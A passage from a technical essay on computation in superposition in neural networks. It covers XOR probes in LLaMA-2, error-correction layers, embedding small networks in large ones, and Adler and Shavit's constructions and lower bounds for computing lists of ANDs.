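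The comparison with superposition has limits. Those experiments assign a value to every task variable on every trial, so the variables are not sparse. Mixing can also make the individual variables harder to recover. In a 2015 model by Orhan and Ma, mixing reduced recovery accuracy more than cutting the neurons' response strength in half did.

### XORs in a language model

If random layers make combinations of features readable, we would expect trained networks to contain many useless combinations. Researchers look for these with probes. In January 2024, Marks reported a surprising case in the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

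The post is about the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. A probe for XOR is more informative than a probe for AND, because comparing a weighted sum of the two features to a cut-off can compute AND but not XOR. To compute XOR, the sum would have to be above the cut-off for both inputs with one active feature and below it for the other two inputs, but the sums for each pair of inputs always add up to the same total. So if a probe finds the XOR of two features, some nonlinear step must have combined them.

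Rohin Shah had suggested that language models make XORs readable even when they have no apparent use for them. Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it with LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", and their negations. Half of the inputs began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks fitted probes to the model's 5,120 layer-14 activations at the final full stop and tested them on a fifth of the statements.

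Shah turned out to be right. Probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect in every case that Marks tried, including the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", which has no obvious use in predicting text. Marks also split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activations from that group. After this, no linear probe could detect the negation itself, but one could still detect the XOR of the negation and "begins with Alice".

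To test whether this was a chance effect of high dimensionality, as in a random layer, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices and repeated the experiment. Marks concluded from the results that chance was not the explanation, and preferred the account that the trained model computes many features that correlate slightly with the AND of the two, and that a probe can add up these weak signals.

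Readers questioned the control. One objected that a network with shuffled weights would not have good general representations to begin with, so its failure is weak evidence about the trained model. Another passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers, and could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. The variance formula may explain this, because every feature contributes to every such input, which makes s as large as the number of features. A vector of fixed length that holds more copies of each feature has room for fewer distinct features, so there is less interference.

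A reader who tried the experiment on a different model had less success. Probes for "Alice" and for the sentiment of Amazon reviews were over 90 per cent accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that a probe can get about 75 per cent by computing the OR, which agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases.

Marks also worried about the number of readable combinations. If the XOR of any two readable features is itself readable, it can be XORed with further features, and N features produce about 2^N readable combinations. A reader replied that, by a theorem of Forster, reading every possible XOR of n features takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions if the features can occur in all combinations. With 5,120 dimensions, n can be at most 24. This limit doesn't apply to pairwise XORs, but it means the argument can't be repeated indefinitely.

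Newgas offers another explanation, in which the network does useful computation but the XORs themselves need not be useful. If a layer uses shared neurons to compute one Boolean function of two features, a probe can usually read every other Boolean function of the two from the same neurons, because only the read-off weights differ. This may even hold for two features that the network never combines. Two separate groups of ANDs may share all their neurons because this averages out errors, and a probe can then also read combinations that take one feature from each group.

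### Why probes for a feature still work

Readable XORs should cause trouble for anyone who probes for a single feature. Suppose we train a probe for feature A on data in which feature B is always absent. A and the XOR of A and B then have the same value on every training example, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two the probe has found. When B is present, A and the XOR have opposite values.

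Marks calculated that if the two directions are perpendicular and equally prominent in the activations, the fitted probe is an equal mixture of them and is 50 per cent accurate on data with B present. Yet probes often work on new data. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, though probes trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

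One possible reason is that XORs are less prominent. When Marks examined the directions along which the activations varied most, negation was visible in the first, "Alice" in the third, and their XOR only from the sixth onwards. Shah argued that we should expect this. If the model computes XORs because they are useful, they are still less useful than the features themselves, so it would devote fewer resources to them. If XORs arise by accident, Shah thought it natural to assume that the effect weakens as more features are combined.

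Newgas makes the argument more precise by comparing the read-off weights. In the trained layers, each neuron gives every feature one of two weights, typically 0.1 or −0.25, so any two features divide the neurons into four classes. Reading one of the features takes total weights of sizes 4, 4, 8/3 and 8/3 on the four classes. Reading their XOR takes total weights of sizes 20/3, 20/3 and 40/3 on three of the classes and none on the fourth. The 40/3 is spread over the smallest class, which contains about one neuron in sixteen, so the individual weights there are especially large. The sum of the squared weights is about twelve times as large for the XOR as for the feature.

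Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, typically on their squares. With the squared penalty, a probe will prefer the feature to the XOR if both fit the training data equally well. Newgas notes that a penalty on the weights' absolute values can reverse this preference for some proportions of the two weights.

For the random ReLU layer, a feature can be read with weights proportional to its own input weights, and the XOR can be read as the sum of two features minus twice their AND. Because the AND signal is weak, the XOR's read-off vector is about eight times as long as the feature's when five features are active, and the ratio grows roughly as √s. The XOR's vector is the feature's own read-off vector plus parts almost perpendicular to it, so mixing any of the XOR into a probe for the feature only makes the weights larger.

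This argument depends on the penalty and on how the network arranges its neurons, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new data. If a network computes a particular XOR because the network needs it, that XOR may be as prominent as an ordinary feature. Including training examples both with and without B is safer, but researchers can do this only for features they have thought of.

### Readable does not mean used

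If a random layer makes 499,500 ANDs readable and the next layer uses only ten of them, a probe on the first layer's activations will still find all 499,500, and it will work as well for the rest as for those ten. The first layer's activations don't show which ten are used, because that depends on the second layer's weights.

Hänni and colleagues think that even a direction that accounts for a large share of the variance, such as 80 per cent, may not be strong evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept. They add that some features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a few active features at a time, may play no part in later computation. Shi and colleagues likewise place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, and require an intervention for claims near the top.

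One could test whether a network uses the AND of A and B by taking an input where both are present and changing the activations so that the AND read-off falls from 1 to 0 while the read-offs of A and B stay the same. If later layers use the AND, the output should move towards what the network produces when the combination is absent. Holding the read-offs of A and B fixed matters because later layers may respond to A and B separately rather than to their combination. Any large enough change to the activations may alter the output, so a useful comparison is a shift of the same size along the read-off for an unrelated pair.

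In a crowded layer, changing the read-off for one AND must also change others. With 10,000 neurons that square their inputs, moving one read-off by 1 shifts the read-off for every other pair by about 0.01, up or down at random. These shifts are harmless if later layers use only a few of the other read-offs, but they could matter if later layers add up thousands.

A network may use an AND even if a small shift along the AND direction has no effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the small language model GPT-2 in which slight changes to the activations had hardly any effect on the output, possibly because the network corrects small errors. The test therefore has to move the read-off all the way from 1 to 0.

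## Compressed inputs and many layers

The constructions so far give every feature its own input coordinate. A layer inside a deep network instead receives a vector that already holds more features than it has dimensions, and the layer's output has to serve as the next layer's input. The compressed input causes fairly little trouble, but the requirement on the output limits how much a deep network can compute in superposition.

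### ANDs of compressed inputs

Let x be the stored vector. The read-off φₖ·x returns feature k with interference of about √(s/d). A neuron that previously summed the features in its random group can sum their read-offs instead. This takes no extra layer, because both steps are linear and one weight matrix can do both.

Hänni and colleagues use this substitution to extend their result to compressed inputs. In their Theorem 2, a d-dimensional vector holds the m features, and a single layer of d ReLUs allows every pairwise AND to be read to within ε if d is Õ(√m/ε²). When each feature had its own input, the width was Õ(1/ε²), which depends on m only through logarithmic factors. With compressed inputs, the width also grows with √m.

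The extra noise comes from the inactive features. With separate input lines, an inactive feature contributes exactly 0 to a neuron. Now it contributes its read-off error, and a neuron's group contains about pm features, nearly all of them inactive. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about

√(pm) · √(s/d).

With 100,000 features, three of them active, in 10,000 dimensions, and groups with p = 0.05, each read-off has an error of only 0.017. But the errors from a group's 5,000 members combine into noise of about 1.2 on each neuron, which is larger than the difference of 1 between one active feature and two that the neuron is supposed to detect.

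Even at the smallest workable p, about 1/√d, the noise is about √(ms/d^(3/2)), which is small only if d is larger than about m^(2/3). This bound is higher than the theorem's √m, but it agrees with the abstract of the same paper, which gives Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons for this task. For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants and logarithms.

The theorem still holds easily, because it lets the designer choose the directions in which the features are stored. Suppose each feature's direction is its codeword, with a 1 for every neuron that should take input from the feature and a 0 for the others. Coordinate i of the stored vector is then the number of active features in neuron i's group. The layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU, and its width is still Õ(1/ε²).

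Random Gaussian weights avoid the extra noise even when the directions are fixed in advance. This is easiest to see with squared neurons. Let w be a neuron's weights, and let the read-off for features k and l multiply the neuron's output (w·x)² by half of (w·φₖ)(w·φₗ). Averaged over random weights, the result is

(φₖ·x)(φₗ·x) + ½(φₖ·φₗ)|x|².

The first term is the product of the two input read-offs, which is close to the AND. The second is typically about s/(2√d), or 0.015 for three active features in 10,000 dimensions. This estimate does not depend on the number of features, because these neurons do not add up separate read-offs. Hänni and colleagues state a similar result for ReLUs, in which m can grow as any fixed power of d while the error stays at Õ(1/√d).

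One layer can therefore make the ANDs of compressed inputs readable with little overhead, but the next layer still has to use them.

### Why values must stay close to 0 and 1

Hänni and colleagues use an example to argue that a later layer needs more than linearly separable features if the gap between present and absent cases can be arbitrarily narrow. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the two features are "x₁ > 0" and "x₂ > 0". Each feature is linearly separable, since one coordinate decides it.

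The points (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) are almost the same, but the AND is true at the first and false at the second. A ReLU layer's slope is bounded, so any read-off gives two such points nearly equal values when they are close enough together. Therefore, for any ε < 1/2, no read-off can stay within ε of the AND on the whole square, however wide the layer is.

The paper's theorem claims more than this, namely that no ReLU layer can make the AND even linearly separable. For these two features the claim is wrong. The smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both are positive, and three ReLUs compute it:

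min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Changing the second feature to "x₂ ≥ 0", so that it is also present at x₂ = 0, fixes the example. The AND is now true at (1, 0) and false at (0, 1), so the read-off has to be larger at (1, 0) than at (0, 1). But the AND is false just below (1, 0) and true just to the right of (0, 1), so the read-off has to be larger just to the right of (0, 1) than just below (1, 0). A continuous function cannot satisfy both conditions, and every ReLU layer is continuous.

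In practice, the main problem is the narrow gap, which any noise can close. ε-linear features avoid this problem, because if x₁ and x₂ are each off by at most ε, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is off by at most 2ε. But the error can double with each gate, so after ten gates in a row it may be a thousand times as large.

### How errors and activity grow

Errors grow even faster in superposition. Suppose a step reads m features from a d-dimensional vector with linear read-offs, then writes each value into a new vector along a new random direction. The read-offs for absent features should be zero but have small errors, so the new vector contains up to m small unwanted pieces. A read-off from the new vector picks up all of them, so its error is about √(m/d) times the previous read-off error, plus the usual interference.

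For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with three features active, the typical error is 0.05 at first, 0.19 after one such step, and 0.63 after two, when a cut-off at 0.5 is nearly useless. The error comes almost entirely from absent features, so a remedy has to set small values to zero.

The number of active features can also grow from layer to layer. If s features are active, s(s − 1)/2 of their pairwise ANDs are true. If a network kept every pair, 10 active features would become 45, then 990, then 489,555. A width that grows moderately with m can't keep up with this growth.

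Hänni and colleagues exclude it by assumption. They consider circuits in which every step has m gates, each with at most two inputs, and guarantee correct results only on inputs for which at most s values are 1 after every step. The circuit's designer has to choose gates that stay within this limit. If the designer chose AND gates at random, the activity would die out instead. With 1,000 features and 10 of them active, 1,000 random pairs contain on average only 0.09 true ANDs. Gates that output 1 when both inputs are 0, such as NOR, are almost useless here because nearly all of them would be active at once.

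The extra true ANDs can increase the error within a single layer, even when the next step has few active features. The paper's detailed theorem on computing a chosen list of ANDs gives an error of s/√d instead of √(s/d), because up to about s² of the outputs may be active.

### Pushing values back to 0 and 1

To stop errors from accumulating, Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. The correction layer takes a vector whose read-offs are all roughly right and outputs one that holds the same features with less error. An example with d = 100,000 units and s = 10 active features shows how it works.

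First, the designer gives each feature a new random codeword. Each unit is included in the codeword with probability 1/√(ds), here one in a thousand, and each included unit gets a sign of +1 or −1 with equal probability. A codeword contains about √(d/s) = 100 units.

Second, each unit sums the old read-offs of all features whose codewords include it, with the corresponding signs. If the read-offs were exact, the sum would be a whole number, usually 0, but +1 or −1 if one of the features is active. Errors in the inactive features' read-offs move the sum away from that number.

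Third, the unit rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A staircase function does this. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number and rises steeply in between, and a single stair is

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

Four stairs cover the range from −2 to 2, so each unit consists of eight ReLUs. If the accumulated error is below 1/3, the staircase removes it completely.

The sum of the active features' codewords remains. Each feature's new read-off is the average over its codeword, taking the signs into account. Two codewords share 1/s of a unit on average, so the ten active features together disturb about one of a codeword's 100 units. This shifts the read-off by about 0.01, which is √(s/d). Occasionally three active features share a unit with the same sign, and the staircase reduces their sum from 3 to 2, but this is too rare to matter.

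The critical step is the rounding. Each unit belongs to the codewords of m/√(ds) features, so an error of ε in every read-off adds up to about ε·√(m/√(ds)). For a fixed s, this stays below 1/3 only if the incoming error is below about

d^(1/4)/√m.

In the example, the incoming error is at least about 0.01, the ordinary interference in a vector of 100,000 dimensions. With a million features, each unit belongs to 1,000 codewords and the noise is 0.32, so almost a third of the units would round to the wrong number. With 100,000 features, the noise is 0.1 and about one unit in a thousand rounds incorrectly. At this size, the layer can handle about as many features as it has units, which is only an eighth of the number of ReLUs, and the savings appear only in much wider layers.

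### Why the width grows as m^(2/3)

Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to prove Theorem 8, their main result for deep networks. The theorem covers circuits with L steps of m gates, where L may be as large as any fixed power of m. A network with 2L layers of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) computes such a circuit to within ε on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse. As m grows, this fraction falls faster than any inverse power of m.

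For a fixed s, the exponent comes from comparing the error left by the layer that computes the ANDs, about 1/√d, with the largest error the correction layer can handle, about d^(1/4)/√m. The first is smaller as long as m is below d^(3/2), so d has to be at least m^(2/3). The same sum appeared above for random groups, where each neuron also combined about m/√d read-offs, each off by 1/√d.

No such comparison supports the exponent of 1/2 in Theorem 2. A single layer that only has to produce readable results can leave errors that would be too large for a correction layer to fix.

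With 10 active features, the factor s² equals 100, and m^(2/3) times 100 is less than m only if there are more than a million features. Even without the constants and logarithms, a circuit with fewer than a million gates per step would therefore need at least as many neurons in superposition as it has gates.

Correction also depends on the features having only a few permitted values. A staircase function can round 0.9 to 1 if 0.9 isn't a permitted value. It can't do this for an angle or a length, because 0.9 may be the correct value.

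### From gates to small networks

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the approach from single gates to arbitrary computations in a forum post, *Circuits in Superposition*. They start with T small networks, each with w neurons per layer, and embed them in one large network with d neurons per layer. At most s of the small networks receive a nonzero input at the same time. The large network has to produce the output of every small network.

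If each neuron in the small networks had its own neuron in the large network, the large network could hold d/w small networks. Bushnaq and Mendel argue that superposition raises this to about (d/w)², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and w = 4, that is an increase from 250 to 62,500. With (d/w)² small networks, their combined number of weights equals that of the large network. Fitting more is impossible in general, because the large network's weights have to contain all the information in the small networks' weights. Bushnaq and Mendel summarize this as there being no superposition in parameter space.

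The small networks can compute anything, and their internal variables need not be sparse or correspond to single directions. However, the networks must be somewhat robust, so that slight noise in their neurons has little effect on later computations. They can be combined into larger circuits by using the output of one as the input to another.

The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. First, their stored vectors overlap, so a small network with no input of its own still picks up a little of what the active ones contain. Second, several small networks use the same neuron in the large network, which gives a wrong value when two of them are active together. The construction copies each small network's neurons to many neurons in the large network and averages them to reduce this second kind of interference. In the post's calculation, the first kind is larger.

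The post's noise calculation was correct only for one layer. A commenter reported getting the same noise after the first layer, but with far too much growth in the noise from layer to layer. The post now has a notice that some of its mathematics was wrong.

The mistake concerns the inactive networks, whose activations should be zero but whose weights are still part of the large weight matrix. After the first layer, each inactive network holds a small error from the active ones. In the second layer, its weights process this error like any other input and pass the result to neurons that active networks are using. This happens in T networks, not just s. Without a countermeasure, the error grows by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer, which is the factor √(m/d) from above with Tw small neurons in place of m features.

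A corrected construction followed in June 2025, based on a different embedding that Bushnaq had suggested. It copies each neuron of the small networks to a few neurons of the large network, arranged so that neurons from two different small networks share at most one large-network neuron. The arrangement changes at random from layer to layer so that the same networks do not repeatedly interfere with each other.

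The noise control relies on the flat part of the ReLU. Each small network must output exactly zero when its input is close enough to zero. A large neuron that serves only inactive networks then has an input below zero and outputs nothing, so the errors stop there. They can continue only through the few neurons that active networks are using. For an active network in layer l, the squared error is roughly

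(l − 1) · s · T · w²/d²

times the squared size of the signal. It grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. The typical error stays small if T is well below d²/(s·w²), and for the worst case on every input the limit is lower by another factor of s and a logarithm. The main claim of the original post, quadratic growth in d, therefore survives.

For l = 1 the formula gives zero, because the designer can choose how the inputs enter, much as in the shortcut for Theorem 2. Only the milder overlap between active networks remains in the first layer. The main difficulty of computing in superposition therefore does not arise in a toy network with one computing layer. To study that difficulty without building a deep network, an experimenter can add noise to the inputs.

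### A test with 557 rotations

A December 2025 test of the corrected construction used weights set by hand. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 small networks, each four neurons wide. Each small network rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. Together the small networks had 2,228 neurons, slightly more than two for every large neuron. Each small neuron had six copies.

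A plain rotation does not meet the robustness requirement, because it turns a small error into an equally small error instead of zero. Each small network therefore also carries an on-indicator, a value that is 1 if the network is active and 0 if not, and performs the rotation only if the indicator is on. Two of the four neurons pass the indicator through a step function at every layer:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

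This is 0 for α below 1/4 and 1 for α above 3/4, so it removes errors of up to 1/4. It is the same technique as the staircase in the error-correction layer, but built into each small network.

The vectors had length 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The results below are for one, two or three active small networks.

| Criterion | Active networks | Rotations with an error below 1 |
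|---|---|---|
| average over active networks | 1 | first 4 of 5 |
| average over active networks | up to 3 | first 3 of 5 |
| worst single network | 1 | first 2 of 5 |
| worst single network | 2 | first 1 of 5 |
| worst single network | 3 | none |

The theory fitted well while the errors were small but failed badly later. For the fifth rotation with one active network, the error formula adapted to these rotations predicts a mean squared error of 0.03, but the measured error was no better than guessing would give.

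The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. The failure that the designers call a seizure started in the on-indicators of inactive networks. Once the error in one of these indicators exceeds 1/4, the step function passes it on, and the network begins to rotate noise. This switches on more neurons, which carry more noise to other networks.

The construction worked reliably when T·w²/d² was below about 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and w = 4, this allows 250 small networks, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same limit holds at other widths, it would take 10,000 neurons per layer to fit ten times as many as without sharing. The asymptotic figure of (d/w)² gives the correct growth rate, but it is little help in estimating how many small networks fit with 1,000 neurons.

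Other designs would do better on this particular task. One reader suggested using more neurons for the on-indicators, or determining early which networks are active and keeping that information. The designers agreed that copying the indicators unchanged from the input would prevent seizures. They had decided against it because it works only if the same networks stay active throughout, and in a realistic network, earlier results would determine which computations come next. They also left out separate error-correction layers, which could clean up the on-indicators but could clean up the rotated vectors only if they were limited to certain angles.

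### Two capacities, m = d^(3/2) and m = d²

The result of Hänni and colleagues implies that a deep network of width d can handle about d^(3/2) features at every step. Adler and Shavit reach almost d² with a construction that restores exact Boolean values by thresholding after each stage. For widths between 1,000 and 4,000, d² is about 30 to 60 times d^(3/2).

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, explain why these results are compatible. They begin with a limit on linear read-offs. The read-offs can be described by an m × m table, where the entry in row k and column j is the amount that feature j contributes to the read-off for feature k. The diagonal entries should be 1, and the others are interference.

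Because everything passes through d dimensions, the table has a rank of at most d. For any such table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The diagonal adds up to m, so the squared entries add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal accounts for only m of this, and the rest is interference. On average, a squared off-diagonal entry is therefore at least

(m − d)/(d(m − 1)),

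which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d.

This is the square of the Welch bound, but it holds even if the read-off vectors differ from the directions in which the features are stored, so no choice of read-offs can bring the average below it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that mathematicians already knew the quantity as the cross frame potential. The average reaches its minimum when the storing directions and the read-offs form the same tight frame, a set of vectors that covers all dimensions evenly.

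No layer can therefore output features with a worst-case linear error much below 1/√d. At m = d^(3/2) features, the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues works only if its input errors are at most about 1/√d. With more features, it would need inputs more accurate than any linear read-off can be. Borobia and colleagues stress that d^(3/2) is the limit for this combination of layers, not for neural networks in general.

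Thresholding avoids the limit because each read-off only has to fall on the correct side of one half. Take a million features stored in 1,000 dimensions along random directions, with five active. The typical interference is 0.07, and no linear scheme can reduce it by much. But one half is seven standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a cut-off classifies all million features correctly on nearly every input. Borobia and colleagues prove that with d² features in d dimensions, this works for most sets of s active features as long as s is below a constant times d/log d. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery to the kind of decoder and see no contradiction in it.

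A layer with 1,000 neurons can't do this directly, because a million cut-offs require a million nonlinear units. The correction layer avoids this problem by rounding sums of many features instead of single features, but the errors of the features in each sum add up.

The number of features the layer can hold depends on the length of the codewords. In the example with 100,000 units and 10 active features, each codeword had 100 units. If it had only 20, every unit would belong to a fifth as many codewords, and the layer could hold five times as many features with the same noise. The advantage increases with width, because the original codewords get longer as √(d/s). If their length stayed at 20, the number of features could grow as d²/s. However, each unit that two active features share would shift a read-off by 1/20 instead of 1/100. A cut-off at one half can tolerate this larger shift, but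 the read-offs would no longer have an error near 1/√d. The corrected construction for small networks also uses a short, fixed length, with six copies per neuron and quadratic growth.

This estimate covers only the rounding step and assumes that the incoming errors are unrelated to the new random signs. Borobia and colleagues leave the general question open, but conjecture that a module about as wide as the stored vector can restore nearly d² features for every sparse input, even when the incoming read-offs have errors as large as a constant times √(d/m). A proof would have to cover noisy inputs, because the vector from the previous layer always contains errors.

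## Computing a chosen list of ANDs, and the least it can cost

The all-pairs layer makes every AND readable, and later layers pick out the ones they use. Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) instead study how to build a network that outputs only the ANDs on a given list of m′ feature pairs, in the list's order. The list may contain any pairs. The m input features arrive in a compressed vector, the results leave in a compressed vector of the same kind, and every layer has fewer neurons than the list has ANDs. The paper gives a construction and proves that no design of fixed depth and precision can handle every list with many fewer neurons.

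### One AND, from vector to vector

Suppose the list contains a million ANDs drawn from 400,000 features, each feature appears in five of them, and each layer has 200,000 neurons. At most two features are active at once, as the basic construction requires.

The stored vector is x = Cy, where y lists every feature's value and C is a random compression matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry of C is 1 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise 0, so each column has about 20 ones. When features 1 and 2 are active, about 40 entries of x are nonzero.

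A decompression matrix D approximately reverses this step. It reads each feature by averaging the stored vector over the feature's 20 places. The average is 1 for features 1 and 2 and exactly 0 for most others, but it is 0.05 for about 1,600 features that share a place with an active feature.

A third matrix, R, brings the two features of each AND together. Every AND on the list gets a random codeword of about 20 neurons for its result, called an output codeword. Both of the AND's features feed these neurons with a weight of 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. If the list pairs feature 1 with feature 2, the 20 neurons of that codeword receive 1 + 1 − 1 when both are active, and output 1. Feature 1 also feeds about 80 neurons for its other four ANDs, but it arrives there alone and the bias cancels it.

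Each neuron takes input from about 200 features, and the errors in their read-offs add up to 0.04 on average. If neither active feature is among a neuron's inputs, the bias easily outweighs this error. If one is, the bias cancels only that feature's contribution, and the 0.04 remains. A bias slightly below −1 would remove the error too.

The matrix A then averages the neurons of each output codeword. This gives a value of about 1 for the AND of features 1 and 2, and 0.05 for the about 2,000 other ANDs that share a neuron with it. A new random compression matrix C′ compresses all million values into 200,000 entries, again adding each value to about 20 of them. Each entry is the sum of the values for about 100 ANDs, and the false ones together contribute 0.01 on average.

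Finally, two ReLU steps clean up each entry x of this vector:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

The result is exactly 0 for x ≤ 1/4 and exactly 1 for x ≥ 3/4. The network applies these steps to the 200,000 compressed entries, because cleaning up the million read-offs directly would take a million ReLUs.

The large matrices exist only while the designer is building the network. R has 400,000 columns and A has a million rows, but the network computes

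C′A ReLU(RDx − 1),

and the products RD and C′A both have 200,000 rows and columns. The designer multiplies the matrices once and keeps only the products.

On most inputs, every entry in this example is exactly right. For some pairs of active features, too many coincidences will fall on the same entry. Adler and Shavit prove that a layer wider by a constant factor very probably avoids this for all pairs. The designer can also test every pair and draw new random matrices if any pair fails.

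The noise determines the required width d. If codewords contain K neurons, the average noise is 4m′K²/d² before the first ReLU and m′K²/d² after the second compression. To keep both small, d must grow in proportion to K√m′. K must be on the order of log m′, because otherwise some of the m′ codewords would have almost no neurons or would overlap too much. The construction therefore needs O(√m′ log m′) neurons. With base-2 logarithms, √m′ log m′ is about 20,000 for a million ANDs, and the example uses ten times that many neurons.

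In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found output codewords in small networks that were trained by gradient descent rather than built by hand.

### Features that appear in many ANDs

Adler and Shavit define the influence of a feature as the number of outputs that can change when the feature changes. For a list of ANDs, this is the number of ANDs that contain the feature. The influence was five in the example, and the method fails when it is much larger.

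If features 1 and 2 each appear in 1,000 ANDs, each feature feeds the neurons of 1,000 codewords, or about 19,000 neurons. About 1,800 neurons receive both features by accident, in addition to the 20 that should. All of them output 1, which raises the entries of the final vector by about 0.9 on average, so no threshold can separate true results from false ones.

The number of accidental meetings grows as t²K²/d, where t is the feature's influence. If d is about K√m′, this number reaches K, the size of a codeword, when t is m′^(1/4). The paper calls features with influence up to this limit light and the rest heavy. For a million ANDs the limit is about 32, though the example can tolerate somewhat more influence because its layer is ten times wider than K√m′.

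As in the all-pairs layer, heavy features get input codewords, which don't depend on the list. Each neuron belongs to a heavy feature's codeword with probability m′^(−1/4), or about 0.03 here. Features 1 and 2 now feed about 6,300 neurons each and share about 200. When both features are active, the shared neurons output 1, whether the two features appear in a thousand ANDs or a hundred thousand.

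Giving all 400,000 features input codewords would not work, because every neuron would take input from about 12,600 of them, and the small read-off errors of the inactive ones would add up to about 2.5, more than the signal. Heavy features are few enough to avoid this. Each AND has two inputs, so a list of m′ ANDs has 2m′ places. A heavy feature fills more than m′^(1/4) of them, so there are fewer than 2m′^(3/4) heavy features.

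The full construction sorts the ANDs into groups and gives each group its own neurons. ANDs of two light features use output codewords, and ANDs of two heavy features use input codewords. In an AND of one light and one heavy feature, the light feature feeds a random part of the heavy feature's codeword. Hänni and colleagues met the same difficulty in their theorem on chosen lists. They treat the list as a graph, with features as points and ANDs as lines between them, and split the graph into pieces in which no point has too many lines.

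### A third active feature

The mixed group is the hardest to handle. Some of its heavy features may appear in more than √m′ ANDs, and the construction gives each of these features a codeword that covers a constant fraction of the group's neurons. If two such features are active together, a large share of the neurons output 1 and the results become useless.

Adler and Shavit add one neuron to deal with this. It takes a weight of 1 from each of these very heavy features and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if two of them are active. A large negative weight from this neuron then sets every result in the mixed group to 0. This is correct when only two features are active, because if both are very heavy, no AND of a light and a heavy feature can be true. If a light feature is also active, such an AND may be true, and the neuron wrongly sets it to 0.

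The paper solves this by making pairs of copies and randomly assigning each feature to one copy in every pair. A copy computes only the ANDs whose two features it contains, and outputs zeros if it contains all three active features. With enough copies, any two of the three active features will be together in some copy without the third. Adding the copies' results and capping the sum at 1 then gives the right answer.

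For 400,000 features, this takes about 260 copies. Each copy contains only a quarter of the ANDs and can be half as wide, but together the copies still have about 26 million neurons, compared with a million for the direct method.

Each additional active feature halves the chance that a copy isolates a given pair, so for s active features the width grows by a factor of s·2^s·log m. Ten active features would require about 120,000 copies. This factor may be unnecessary, because the copies are needed only for the one suppressing neuron, and most parts of the construction work with any fixed number of active features.

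The limit of two active features also restricts what the network can compute by chaining steps. The thresholds leave no error, so any number of steps can follow each other without accumulating noise. But with only two active features, at most one AND on the list is true, so a second list of ANDs applied to the results would produce only zeros. Deep circuits of ANDs are useful only with more active features, and then the factor of s·2^s applies.

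There is also reason to doubt that anyone can drop the limit on active features altogether. Suppose the list pairs each bit of a string u with the bit in the same position of a string v, where both strings have m′ bits. The ANDs are all false exactly when u and v have no 1 in the same place, which makes them orthogonal vectors. According to the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can find an orthogonal pair in a large collection of vectors much faster than by comparing all pairs. A sufficiently compact network that computed these ANDs for inputs with any number of 1s could speed up the search. Adler and Shavit cite work by Ryan Williams on how the conjecture relates to circuit size.

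### Counting the lists

The lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. A fixed set of m′ pairs can be listed in m′! orders. The number of layers, the ReLUs and the rule for reading the output vector are the same for every list, so only the weights and biases can determine which list the network computes. Two different lists must therefore have different weights or biases, because otherwise the network would give the same outputs for both and be wrong for at least one.

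With B bits to describe the weights and biases, there are at most 2^B possible networks. Therefore

B ≥ log₂(m′!),

which grows as m′ log m′. For a million ANDs it is 18.5 million bits.

A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the network can hold a fixed multiple of d² bits, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first bound on capacity that grows more slowly than exponentially.

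Their construction's growth rate is within a factor of √(log m′) of the bound's. The weights in RD and C′A take few distinct values, and a suitable code stores them in a constant number of bits each on average. The gap is much larger at a realistic size. With two weight matrices and eight bits per weight, a network with 1,075 neurons per layer can hold 18.5 million bits, whereas the example used 200,000 neurons. This count shows only that 1,075 neurons per layer could hold enough information, and nobody has a design that small.

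This count does not depend on the ANDs. The paper proves the same bound for networks that only reorder m′ features, which involves no logic. Information about which input goes where takes up the space.

This also means that superposition reduces the number of neurons needed but cannot reduce the number of parameters much. The direct method has two nonzero weights for each AND, or two million in the example. Recording which 2 of the 400,000 features each neuron uses takes about 37 million bits, only twice the minimum. The matrices RD and C′A have about 1.2 billion nonzero weights. Bushnaq and Mendel ran into the same limit when they embedded small networks in a large one.

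### Networks that make some mistakes

Trained networks rarely get every input right, so a bound that applied only to perfect networks would be of limited use. If the mistakes are random and each answer is right more than half the time, the original argument still applies after running the network repeatedly and taking the majority answer. The argument is harder to extend to networks that always get particular inputs wrong.

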